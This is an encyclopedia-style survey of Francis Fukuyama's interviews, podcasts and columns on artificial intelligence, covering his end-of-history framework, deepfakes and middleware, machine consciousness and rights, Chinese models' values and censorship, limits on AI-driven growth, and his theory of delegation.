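# Francis Fukuyama's interviews and talks on artificial intelligence

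## Fukuyama's ideas and his earlier talks on technology

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. In his most famous book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that no political system meets human needs better than liberal democracy. According to his university biography, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Francis Fukuyama* (2025), he worked at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and at the US State Department before Stanford, and he sat on the President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2004. He came to artificial intelligence (AI) late, through his earlier interests in biotechnology and the internet. In 2002 he thought information technology did so little harm that governments could mostly leave it alone, but by 2026 he was arguing for slowing AI down. Much of what he has said about AI comes from podcasts, lectures and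 Stanford events, and it draws on the vocabulary of his books.

### The end of history and the desire for recognition

Fukuyama explained to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in August 2026 that "end" in "the end of history" means a target or direction, and that "history" is close to what people now call modernisation or development. His thesis is about where the long development of political systems is heading, and it allows for wars and elections to continue. He took the framework from Hegel, the German philosopher who held that each political order gives way to another because it contains contradictions it cannot resolve. He also drew on Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught an influential seminar on Hegel in Paris. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, because the French Revolution had by then stated the principle of equal rights and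 the rest of the world had only to catch up.

In *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, the podcaster Joe Walker describes two forces that drive the process. The first is science and the economy, because knowledge accumulates and military and commercial rivalry pushes every country to adopt it. This explains why countries modernise but not why they choose democracy, since the American and French revolutions came before either country had industrialised. The second force is the desire for recognition.

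Fukuyama's word for that desire is thymos. It comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates separates the soul into desire, reason and a third part that wants respect. Fukuyama then distinguishes isothymia, a word he made up for the wish to count as everyone's equal, from megalothymia, the wish for recognition as superior. His evidence is that people give up material advantage for standing. Gay couples, he told Mounk, could have secured inheritance rights through civil unions, and they held out for marriage because they wanted equal dignity. He also cited experiments in which a player turns down free money when the other player keeps too large a share. (He called this the dictator game; the version with a right of refusal is the ultimatum game.)

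Fukuyama argues that liberal democracy satisfies isothymia by giving all citizens the same rights and a share in government. Communist states could offer jobs and health care but no share in government. Megalothymia remains a problem because some people will never settle for equality.

Fukuyama told Mounk that one of the book's arguments, that a country will open up politically once it grows rich and acquires a middle class, "has simply been disproven." China reached that point years ago and has not opened up. Fukuyama still doubts that other countries could copy the Chinese system, but he said he would accept that he was wrong if the United States has decayed into disorder and China leads the world in another generation, which is longer than he expects to live.

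### Factor X and the open end of science

Fukuyama himself saw science as the weak point of his thesis. In a 1999 essay for *The National Interest*, which Walker quotes, he wrote that history cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end". He judges political systems by how well they fit human nature, so if a technology changes human nature, the standard changes too, and liberal democracy may no longer be the best fit.

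*Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is his book about that possibility. Its central concept is Factor X, the quality that entitles people to equal dignity. Fukuyama infers that people must share such a quality because modern politics treats them as equal in dignity despite their differences in talent, sex, wealth and culture. He argues that reason, language, moral choice, sociability, emotion and consciousness each fall short alone, and that Factor X is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", which every member of the species has the genetic endowment to become. He gives emotions special weight because he thinks human values come from them. He wrote only briefly about machines, judging that they would probably come very close to human intelligence but that nobody could explain how they would acquire feelings.

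In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York on his book of the same name, Fukuyama (2002) warned that genetic enhancement could undermine equal rights. He borrowed an image from Thomas Jefferson, who had written that nature did not make some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs to ride them. Enhancement could create that division if rich parents bought genetic advantages for their children, who would then pass them on. The empirical claim beneath equal rights, that people everywhere are much alike, would slowly become false.

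Walker questions the definition. If Factor X is defined as the bundle of human traits, then only humans can have it, so he asks whether Neanderthals would have had natural rights, or a separate set of their own. He says the question is serious because Fukuyama fears a world with several grades of being and several sets of rights. Factor X explains why humans are equal to one another, but it gives little help in deciding what anyone owes to a creature with only part of the bundle.

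### What the internet taught him

Fukuyama told a Carnegie Council audience in 2002 that information technology tended to spread power out and had accompanied the growth of democracy over the previous generation. He thought governments were right to regulate it lightly because it "does not produce much by way of social harms". He considered biotechnology less safe, calling it "a different kettle of fish". A later newsletter interview, *My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy*, begins with this contrast and his earlier description of the information revolution as "benign".

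In *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, published by the online journal American Purpose in August 2023, Fukuyama gave Mathilde Fasting of Civita, a Norwegian think tank, a full account of what he had got wrong. He and many others had expected wider access to information to spread power and so benefit democracy. Power did spread, but the internet also eliminated the hierarchies that had certified and verified information. Trust fell, and people who had once disagreed about values began to disagree about simple facts as well. His example is the 2020 US presidential election, which one part of the country believes was stolen from Donald Trump, regardless of the evidence. An election settles a dispute only if the losers accept the count, so a democracy without shared facts can lose its means of settling disputes.

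By October 2025 Fukuyama was treating the internet as the main explanation for populism. In *It's the Internet, Stupid* (2025), he argued that it explains both the timing of the populist wave and the prominence of conspiracy theories in it. In *The Real Cause of Populism*, an episode of his podcast *Frankly Fukuyama*, he and Jeremiah Johnson of the Center for New Liberalism reached the same conclusion about social media. He made the case again in a Stanford lecture on 7 October, which was about the internet and social media rather than AI. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Reimagining Democracy' launches for its second year* (2025), the dean Debra Satz objected that the United States had been through illiberal periods before. Fukuyama answered that "the ability to reach mass audiences is different" now.

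That answer is weaker than the argument he used it to defend. Fukuyama had told Fasting that radio and television let dictators reach mass audiences in the twentieth century, so the internet's reach alone is not new. His own account supplies a better explanation, which is that no one now checks what goes out. He also told Fasting that the gap between graduates and everyone else undoubtedly fuels much of today's populism, which complicates the claim that the internet is the leading cause. Both claims can be true, but the timing argument alone does not show which cause matters more.

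### Deepfakes and targeting

Fukuyama first discussed AI as something that would worsen an existing problem. Deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video that seem real, remove one of the last kinds of evidence that people on opposite sides might both accept. He told Fasting that the damage would reach the courts, where a lawyer could dismiss a genuine photograph as a fabrication. This tactic requires no forgery, only that people know convincing fakes are possible. The student newspaper The Tiger reported that he described the reverse case in an October 2024 lecture at Clemson University in South Carolina, in which someone gives the authorities fake crime footage to hide who the real criminals are.

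An audience member at the Fasting event asked whether AI would speed up democratic decline. Fukuyama named two challenges: this loss of certainty and manipulation through targeted advertising. He said AI could make the manipulation adaptive, automatically changing its approach when people notice that someone is targeting them. As an example, he said Twitter had shown less pro-Ukrainian material after Elon Musk bought it. That is one user's impression, and it illustrates an owner's control over a feed more than an adaptive system. He also described China's social credit system as a new level of monitoring of individuals, but pointed out that it had not stopped people from protesting against the zero-COVID policy.

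Neither challenge involved machines escaping human control or threatening human survival. The question was about democracy, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought about existential risk in 2023. He proposed the modest remedy of using technology to counter the harms of technology.

Fukuyama was also wary of forecasts. In his April 2023 column for American Purpose, *AI, Technology, and Equality*, he had considered whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created or reduce inequality. When Fasting raised the subject, Fukuyama agreed with economists that information technology had widened the gap between educated and less educated people. But he said the same shift from factory work to screens had brought enormous numbers of women into paid work, a fall in inequality that he thinks people overlook.

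### Middleware and certified information

Fukuyama's best-known proposal, middleware, predates his interest in deepfakes. In a January 2020 column on Project Syndicate's *Francis Fukuyama* page, he argued that antitrust reform should come before leaving the regulation of online speech to the platforms. He then worked with five colleagues, including the computer scientist Ashish Goel and the former European politician Marietje Schaake, on middleware as a different way to weaken the platforms' power. On 28 April 2021, he spoke at American Purpose's event *Technology and Democracy* with Jeff Gedmin, the journal's editor-in-chief, and Zach Graves, head of policy at the Lincoln Network. He published a journal article, "Making the Internet Safe for Democracy", the same month.

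He explained the mechanism to the Center for International Private Enterprise in *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*, some time after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Users choose an independent company to filter and rank what a large platform delivers to them. The company might add fact-checks or reorder news results to suit the user's preferences. The platform keeps running but loses much of its editorial power. Fukuyama thinks the core problem is scale, because a few companies can amplify some voices and silence others to a degree that no earlier medium could. Since the First Amendment protects much false and hateful speech from government, he looks for a remedy that leaves the choice to users rather than the state.

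This diagnosis is in tension with the one he gave Fasting. One is that too few people control what the public sees, and the other is that nobody vouches for it. Both can be true if the platforms took over the old gatekeepers' power without their duty to check, but middleware fixes only the concentration of control. A voter who believes that the 2020 election was stolen can pick a filter that favors that claim, so competition among filters could entrench the separate versions of reality that worry Fukuyama most.

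His other idea addresses facts directly. At Clemson he called for a system of certified information, so that certain questions would no longer be up for debate. He had described a narrower, more practical version to Fasting, in which AI-based tools certify the provenance of a digital file. Provenance can show that a photograph came from a particular camera at a particular time, but not that an election was fair. Both kinds of certificate work only if the public trusts whoever issues them, and he says the internet destroyed that trust.

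Fukuyama bases his optimism about technology on history. He told CIPE that "tech-driven problems often have tech-driven solutions", and that societies had not given up on radio even though it had helped Hitler. But his examples are less reassuring than he suggests. In the Fasting conversation, he recalled that Europe adjusted to printing only after it had led to 150 years of religious warfare.

### The Stanford panel of May 2024

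On 23 May 2024 Fukuyama moderated a panel on AI and the global order for alumni of the Stanford master's programme he directs. He said little himself. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Weighing AI's Impact on the Global Order and Security*, he pointed out that an AI lab at Stanford could not afford leading-edge technology, while the United States and China had far greater resources. He said people worried about "whether these two countries are going to dominate the AI race" and leave everyone else behind.

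The panelists disagreed about how far that concentration goes. David Lobell, who studies food security and the environment, replied that people had reproduced the companies' models within days of release. The law professor Nathaniel Persily also stressed how widely the tools had spread, but he saw this as a problem for regulators, who could not deal with AI by supervising a few companies with closed systems. He wanted rules requiring developers to disclose what they release, and doubted that anyone yet knew what a full audit of an AI system would look like. Jared Dunnmon, an adviser at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, suggested a body that would review AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

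Anja Manuel, director of the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum, spoke most directly to a problem Fukuyama had raised the year before. He had told Fasting that if Europe or the United States regulated AI alone, China might pull ahead and use the technology against them, and that without a global scheme "we're stuck in this competition". Manuel thought governments would eventually have to negotiate, on the model of arms control. She also worried about the incentive to let AI do more and more of the fighting.

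Persily also said that "AI is not social media," meaning that AI is more pervasive than any platform and raises different kinds of problems. The distinction matters for Fukuyama's approach because until then he had mostly reasoned from social media to AI. Middleware, for instance, needs a large platform to attach to. It might filter a deepfake out of someone's feed, but it can't stop a person from making one at home or a government from letting a machine make decisions in war.

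## The 2025 Joe Walker interview on artificial general intelligence

Until 2025, Fukuyama had talked about AI mainly as something that would make the internet's problems worse. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Joe Walker asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Walker asked whether such machines might win rights, design a better political system or leave people with nothing useful to do. The Jolly Swagman Podcast released the 78-minute episode on 31 July 2025. Walker probably recorded it a few months earlier, because Fukuyama predicts in it that Donald Trump will soon drop Elon Musk, and the two had fallen out publicly by early June.

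### Forecasts and biotechnology

Fukuyama began by saying that he does not like to speculate about the future. He said that Thomas Edison could have predicted almost nothing about how electricity would be used over the next hundred years. He was still sure that AI would matter a great deal, unlike cryptocurrency, which he considers useless. He argued that societies have always adapted to new technology after a delay, and he expected a longer delay this time because AI would move faster. This argument holds however people end up using AI, so his warning about Edison does not undermine it. But it depends on AI moving faster, and for that he cited only what everybody around him seemed to think.

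Fukuyama still thought biotechnology was the more fundamental threat, despite the disruption the internet had caused, because heritable gene editing could change human nature. He also opposes life extension, because societies change when one generation replaces another. Walker objected that longer lives might still do more good than harm overall. Fukuyama granted that older people accumulate knowledge and skill, but thought much of it becomes rigid and out of touch. He remarked that nobody wants to die, but did not otherwise weigh his objections against the value of the extra years to the people who would live them.

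### Can a machine feel anything?

Ian McAuley, an Australian commentator, wrote in *Public ideas* that Fukuyama was inclined to dampen the hype about AI, and took him to believe that humans cannot be replicated. Fukuyama was less certain than that. He did call the Turing test ridiculous. In that test, a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Chatbots already come close, he said, and most people would still think they lack consciousness and real emotions. (Alan Turing offered the test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. He did not claim that a machine that passes is a human being, which is how Fukuyama described it.)

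Fukuyama had made the same objection in 2002, writing in *Our Posthuman Future* that a machine "will obviously not have any subjective awareness" of what it is doing, according to Walker's notes on the book. By 2025 he was less certain. He said that whether machines would really have feelings was "still an open question", which is a weaker reason for withholding rights from them.

Fukuyama took his main argument from *Nonzero*, a book by his friend Robert Wright. A person who touches a flame feels pain and pulls away. An engineer could program a robot with a heat sensor to withdraw its hand at a certain temperature, and it would feel no pain. Wright therefore asked why subjective feelings exist at all. Fukuyama concluded that behaviour cannot show whether a machine feels anything, and said he had no idea how anyone would find out. He was annoyed with computer scientists such as Marvin Minsky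 who, he said, expect consciousness to appear once a computer reaches the scale of a brain.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott takes the opposite view. He grants that a computer could apparently make the same sensory discriminations as a person and experience nothing. But he argues that a truly intelligent robot would have to exhibit something very much like consciousness, and that this is exactly what people mean by the word. Wright's puzzle does not disprove his argument. If pain does something for an animal that a simple reflex cannot do, a capable enough machine may need it too. If pain merely accompanies certain kinds of processing, it might accompany a machine's too.

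Fukuyama is far more confident that dogs have emotions than that chatbots do. He says his own dog dreams, makes eye contact and is happy to see him, and he does not think he is only projecting when he credits her with emotions. But he rejects the same kind of behavioural evidence for chatbots. One possible defence, which he did not make in the interview, is that dogs share much of their evolutionary history with humans, whereas companies train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot would talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

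The comparison with dogs also affects Factor X, Fukuyama's basis for equal dignity. He likened a dog to a three- or four-year-old child, who can suffer but should not vote. Asked about Neanderthals, he admitted "a real problem" and similarly suggested that they might deserve protection from suffering but not a share in political decisions. So a creature can have some rights but not others, depending on its capacities.

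A chatbot is roughly the opposite of a dog, in that it has language and reasoning but, as far as Fukuyama can tell, no feelings. If the vote depends on a capacity for political choice and protection depends on a capacity to suffer, a chatbot has a better claim to the vote than to protection. Fukuyama would surely reject that conclusion, since he called inner feeling "kind of crucial" to believing that an AI is human. But if the vote also requires feeling, then every right depends on a quality that he does not know how to detect.

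### Rights by persuasion

Walker tried to set the philosophy aside by supposing that AI has no inner experience, as in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them. If the AI still convinces people that it is conscious, Walker said, that may be all that matters in politics. He mentioned Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that one of the company's early models was conscious, and suggested that better and more persuasive models might demand political rights and get them. Fukuyama replied, "Well, yeah, maybe. Maybe."

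When Walker asked whether an AI would need thymos, the desire for recognition, before it deserved rights, Fukuyama went back to the difference between imitating anger and feeling it. When Walker imagined millions of people like Blake Lemoine, Fukuyama declined to predict what would happen. He said the big issue would be whether people let machines make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected that they would.

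So the challenge stands, and it is especially awkward for Fukuyama because recognition is central to his account of politics. In his own example, gay couples won the right to marry by persuading other citizens, but citizens can also be persuaded of something false. He could have answered that granting rights because of a false belief would still be a mistake. That would protect his philosophy but leave Walker's question unanswered, since Walker was asking what would happen, not what would be justified.

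The millions of people Walker described may already exist. The Sentience Institute found in a 2023 US survey that 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient, which would be roughly 26 million adults. But people who believe this may not demand anything. In the paper on the survey, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), 38% supported legal rights for AI if it was sentient, and the institute found that 69% would ban the development of sentient AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers 353 people who had used AI for emotional support, a group one might expect to be more sympathetic. In September 2025, 38% of them favoured limited rights for some very advanced AIs, and only 8% thought such AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans.

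The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that societies will have to decide how to treat AI before they have adequate scientific grounds. Some legislators have already started to decide. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

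Hoel and Aguirre also describe a route to rights that Walker and Fukuyama did not discuss. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely, which would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation even if nobody believed it was conscious.

Walker also asked whether Asian countries might be the first to grant AI rights, and Fukuyama again answered "maybe". He thinks most Asian cultures draw no sharp line between human and non-human, and he noted that in Daoism and Shinto, spirits can inhabit desks, temples and even computer chips. But in his 2002 book, he linked the lack of a sharp line to a somewhat lower regard for the sanctity of human life. That is a reason for doubt, because blurring the line could weaken the idea of individual rights rather than raise the standing of machines.

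### Could a superintelligence design a better political order?

Walker asked Fukuyama whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could come up with a better political order for today's world than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it could not. He said that mathematically minded people often misunderstand political intelligence, which is "completely contextual". A policy that works in China may fail in India, and one that works in one Indian state may fail in the next. He added that the best leaders also draw on their own experiences to empathise with people and see pitfalls. He doubted that a computer could extract all this from its surroundings and weigh each part properly.

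Fukuyama's point about context is weaker than his point about lived experience. He teaches comparative politics, so he must think that people can pass on much of their knowledge of context in words, and a superintelligence would presumably have read more of those words than any professor. Lived experience is harder to replace, since much of what a good politician knows is never written down. But Fukuyama complained that people misuse the idea of lived experience to silence anyone who has not had a particular experience. He would need to explain why a machine that has read millions of first-person accounts would understand less than a historian does.

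Fukuyama also believes that political systems evolve by trial and error, so nobody can design one in advance. This objection applies equally to human philosophers. He conceded that a machine might "iterate enough" to work its way towards something helpful.

Finally, Fukuyama said that nobody would want to give up power if the computer recommended rule by smart machines or smart oligarchs. He is probably right, but Walker had asked whether the machine could produce a plan, not whether people would adopt it. His objection also fits poorly with his suspicion, a few minutes earlier, that people will let machines make life-and-death decisions. People may hand over power gradually even if they would never give it up all at once.

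The remark about oligarchs echoed an earlier exchange. Walker had asked what political order would suit a society of emotionless AIs. Fukuyama said there would never be one and talked about technology billionaires instead. He said that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Musk were edging towards belief in a "technocratic aristocracy", in which smarter people have an intrinsic right to rule, and that some of them had become overtly anti-democratic. He did not quote any of them. He said they think this way because they excel at one kind of reasoning and take it for the most important human quality.

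### Western models and Chinese politics

Walker also raised an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), Cowen wrote that even Chinese models "think like Westerners", because their developers rely on Western sources and probably on the output of OpenAI's models. He expected this to nudge everyone who uses the models, including the Chinese Communist Party, in American directions over time. Fukuyama first said he could not answer the question, then reasoned that models pick up the cultural habits of the writing they learn from, so Chinese models would lose any Western bias once their developers trained them on Chinese material. He was not hopeful that exported biases would undermine the Chinese system.

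His conclusion has held up better than his reasoning. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans. In one survey, which asks whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, the tilt towards American answers was about ten times as large as the difference made by a model's country of origin. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only slightly.

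*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports a similar result for two versions of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also places DeepSeek far from Chinese values on some measures, but it finds that Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, matches them closely.

These surveys mostly leave out politics, where the Chinese government imposes its own rules. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and another Chinese model, BaiChuan, about 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The gap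 was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that censorship rules are an important cause, though Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved this. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports a modest effect in the same direction, with DeepSeek's judgments differing most from those of Western models on questions about institutions asked in Mandarin.

A Chinese user may therefore get a fairly American opinion about divorce but no answer to a question about a dissident. Cowen had allowed for censorship on a few political issues and thought it would not change the models' basic outlook, but those issues matter most for liberal democracy in China.

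In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found material from Chinese state media in training datasets. When they trained an open model further on such material, it gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions. This supports Fukuyama's premise that models absorb the outlook of the text they are trained on. It does not settle his dispute with Cowen over whether talking to a model changes anyone's politics.

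### Work, ambition and basic income

Walker began his questions about work with megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior. Fukuyama has argued that liberal democracy gives people with this desire a useful outlet in business, which keeps them away from politics and war. Walker asked what would replace that outlet if machines did all the useful work and everyone lived on a universal basic income. Fukuyama replied that Trump and Musk were already intervening in politics because of their megalothymia. But both men had businesses to run, so their example suggests that business was never a reliable outlet and does not show what would happen without one.

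Walker suggested a gentler possibility from Kojève, who visited Japan in 1959 and thought its aristocrats had put their ambition into flower arranging and Noh theatre during centuries of peace. Fukuyama thought video games already played that role, but he saw this as a problem because players have as many lives as they want and face no consequences for the risks they take. Near the end of the interview, in an answer about war, he said that people whose lives are too peaceful will create danger for themselves because they want struggle for its own sake.

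Fukuyama mostly rejected the idea that useful work would run out, although by 2026 he was warning of job losses himself. He argued that human desire has no limit, so people stay active however rich they become. Billionaires could lie in bed all day, he said, but they are "all out there doing stuff". Walker answered that people would still have projects, but might not earn an income from them if AIs could do the same work much more cheaply. Fukuyama replied that people already make their living from products that nobody needs.

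That does not answer Walker's point. Unlimited desire means unlimited demand for goods and services, but customers have no reason to pay a person for what a machine does better and more cheaply. The billionaires support Walker's side, since they have projects and do not need the pay. Fukuyama could have drawn a better reply from his own theory. If people want recognition from other people, some work will keep its value because a human does it, as sport does now. But most people probably could not earn a living that way.

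Fukuyama was most emphatic about basic income, which he said would never be tenable. He argued that people take their salary as a sign of their use to society, and that pride makes them resist living on government money. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) offers some support. In its May 2026 survey, 64% of US adults agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% preferred the statement that it would free people to find greater purpose. That majority falls short of the "pretty universal" reaction Fukuyama described, and neither statement mentioned basic income.

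Pride can make people prefer a job to a payment only while there are jobs. If machines had taken them all, people would be choosing between the payment and nothing, and they could accept the payment even if they resented it. Fukuyama's argument shows at most that money would not replace everything people get from work. Walker raised a more troubling version of it when he discussed the landed gentry, whom some people treat as a model for life without jobs. He said the gentry lived well without working but got their recognition from being masters. People living on a basic income would not have that source of recognition.

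## Podcasts on the limits of intelligence and on giving authority to machines

Fukuyama turned two of his columns about AI into short episodes of his podcast, *Frankly Fukuyama*. In one he argues that very intelligent machines will achieve less than their makers expect, because intelligence alone does not produce economic growth. In the other he argues that people will give machines enough authority to endanger human survival. Both draw on his long interest in how governments, armies and companies get things done.

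### What holds growth back

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama (2025) challenged forecasts that AI will let advanced economies grow by 10, 15 or 20% a year, when 2 to 3% now counts as substantial. The column appeared in the online magazine Persuasion on 8 October. The spoken version runs for under six minutes and is dated 7 November on Persuasion's *Frankly Fukuyama Podcast* page.

Fukuyama said he could not judge whether superintelligence was possible, and assumed for the sake of argument that it was. He mainly claims that a lack of intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on growth, meaning the shortage that must ease before anything else can help. He pointed out that people collectively have more cognitive ability today than ever before. That is weak evidence, because the world also produces more energy than it used to, and energy can still be scarce. His argument is stronger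 when he names what he thinks the real constraints are.

One limit is the supply of material resources. Fukuyama doubts that the planet could support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and he thinks that at 10% growth China, America and Europe would soon run short of land, water and energy. As an example, he told Mounk that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz shook the world economy by cutting off a single resource, oil and gas. He also dismissed as absurd Elon Musk's prediction that within ten years people would have everything they wanted and would not need money.

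Another constraint is the need for trial and error. Designers build something, watch it fail and change it, and Fukuyama wrote that no amount of superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to replace this. He overstates the point, because a simulation need not be perfect to spare an engineer many failed prototypes. Earlier in the same column he praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which biologists previously had to work out in the laboratory. His remarks to Mounk about manual skill support a more modest claim. A good mechanic knows by feel how much force will free a stuck bolt without stripping it, and Fukuyama thinks a country that stops doing such work loses knowledge it can hardly recover.

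### Dhaka's water supply

Fukuyama's third constraint is political. In the column, he recalled a presentation by an engineer from a leading AI company, who said that AGI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. When he retold the story to Mounk in August 2026, he said the engineer worked for OpenAI. Fukuyama, who teaches several cases on water supply in South Asia, used Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, as a counterexample. He said people there already know what a good water system looks like, but criminal gangs make money from the existing supply and the government is too weak to enforce the law against them.

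The column lists more opponents. Residents do not want to pay higher bills, unionised water workers fear automation, business owners do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. Fukuyama wrote that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but "will have no way of overcoming them."

This answers the engineer well, but it is a weaker answer to the growth forecasts, which were about advanced economies that already have clean water. Fukuyama also assumes that the solution must be a municipal network. Technology sometimes bypasses a failing institution, as mobile phones did in countries where the state telephone company had never laid enough lines. A very cheap way to purify water at home would take some business from the gangs, though somebody would still have to supply the water.

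The unarmed opponents might also respond to persuasion. On 24 November 2025 Fukuyama released a conversation with Jim Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist who developed deliberative polling, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups and answers the same survey before and after. According to Stanford's *Jim Fishkin on Deliberation and Democracy*, they discussed the role of AI and how to keep deliberation from delaying public infrastructure. If AI could moderate hundreds of small groups at once, a city could consult far more people about a new water system. The software would have little power if it only kept time and called on quiet participants, but a good deal more if it wrote the summary that officials act on.

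### The arithmetic of 10% growth

In an essay of September 2026, Fukuyama put a number on the material objection: an economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years. To check this, multiply output by 1.10 each year and find the number of years, n, at which it reaches twice its starting level:

1.10ⁿ = 2, so n = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.10 = 0.693 ÷ 0.0953 ≈ 7.3 years.

At 2% growth, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or about 35 years. In that time, the faster economy grows to about 28 times its original size. If every unit of output still took as much water, steel and energy as it does today, the faster economy would need 28 times as much of each, and Fukuyama would clearly be right.

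But economic output measures the value of goods and services, and a better medicine can be worth far more than an old one without containing any more material. To keep total material use level, the material needed for each unit of output would have to fall by about 2% a year in an economy growing at 2%, and by about 9% a year in one growing at 10%. So fast growth does not have to exhaust the planet, but avoiding that would require the material needed per unit to fall very rapidly for decades.

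Fukuyama also conceded to Mounk that most of the wealth in an economy like America's comes from "people sitting in front of computers", and that AI will replace many of them. In the column, he had written that growth ultimately depends on building real objects.

A made-up example shows how far both statements can hold. Suppose that 70 of every 100 hours of work are cognitive and 30 are physical, that everything people buy needs both in that proportion, and that machines take over all the cognitive work at no cost. If everyone who loses a desk job moves to physical work, the hours of physical work rise from 30 to 100, and output rises to about 3.3 times its old level. Output then stops rising until machines can do the physical work too. At 10% growth a year, it would take between 12 and 13 years to reach that level.

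In this example, the economy does face a material bottleneck, but it could grow at the rate Fukuyama doubts for more than a decade before reaching it. The boom would be shorter if office workers could not retrain as builders, and longer if people spent more on things that need little physical work. His argument is therefore a better reason to think that explosive growth might not last than to think that it could not begin.

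Fukuyama has good reason to expect the physical side to be slow. Mounk recalled that in 2017 or 2018 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed out of a window and predicted that robots would be building houses on the field outside within two years. Fukuyama thinks such forecasts come from people who have spent their careers with software, which a company can copy for millions of users without building much. He still allowed for "huge productivity gains" from AI in the column, and by August 2026 he was telling Mounk that people underestimated the coming job losses.

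### Fukuyama's theory of delegation

In the Dhaka example, the machine only gives advice. Fukuyama's second argument is about what happens when people let machines act. He bases it on a theory of delegation he had developed for human organisations.

He told Walker that the theory began in the late 1990s, when many people in Silicon Valley thought the internet would do away with bosses. Fukuyama was then at RAND, where he and his colleague Abe Shulsky studied whether the US Army could learn from these flatter companies. After visiting bases and talking to officers, they concluded that the army already understood the point. After Vietnam it had borrowed heavily from Auftragstaktik, a German doctrine under which generals set only the broadest direction and leave as much as possible to the lowest level of command. They do so because the lieutenants attacking a village know what is happening there,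 unlike a general 100 kilometres away.

Fukuyama found the same principle in Toyota's factories, where every worker on the assembly line could pull a cord to stop the whole line if they saw a defect. He traces the reasoning to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that markets work better than central planning because most useful economic knowledge is local, and in markets the buyers and sellers who have that knowledge set the prices.

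Fukuyama's other reason for delegating is expertise. In *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013), he wrote that the boss may have formal authority, but the agent, the person who carries out the work, is often better placed to decide. He added in *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (The American Interest, 2013) that the need to delegate grows as an organisation gets larger and its surroundings more complex.

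How much authority to delegate depends on the capacity of the people who receive it. Fukuyama told Walker that the US Federal Reserve can safely have a lot of autonomy because it has a staff of economists with doctorates. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, employs many people whose education ended at high school, so he would give them simple rules and not ask them to judge who looks like a terrorist. In a Stanford talk described in Stanford CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy*, he drew the relationship between autonomy and performance as an upside-down U, in which some autonomy improves an organisation's work but too much makes it worse.

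Fukuyama's warning about giving authority to machines is the opposite of his usual advice to human organisations, which is to delegate more. He told Walker that most dysfunctional organisations do not delegate enough, and that Musk's campaign against the federal bureaucracy was "180 degrees wrong" because officials already have too many rules to follow.

### From delegation to existential danger

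Fukuyama first gave that warning in a column, *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), which RealClearBooks reposted on 16 June 2025. He probably published it earlier that month, since a reader's comment describes Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June as very recent. The podcast version, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, lasts less than nine minutes. It is not among the episodes that Persuasion lists between 31 October 2025 and 8 May 2026, so it most likely came out between June and October 2025. The warning about authority therefore came before the column on superintelligence.

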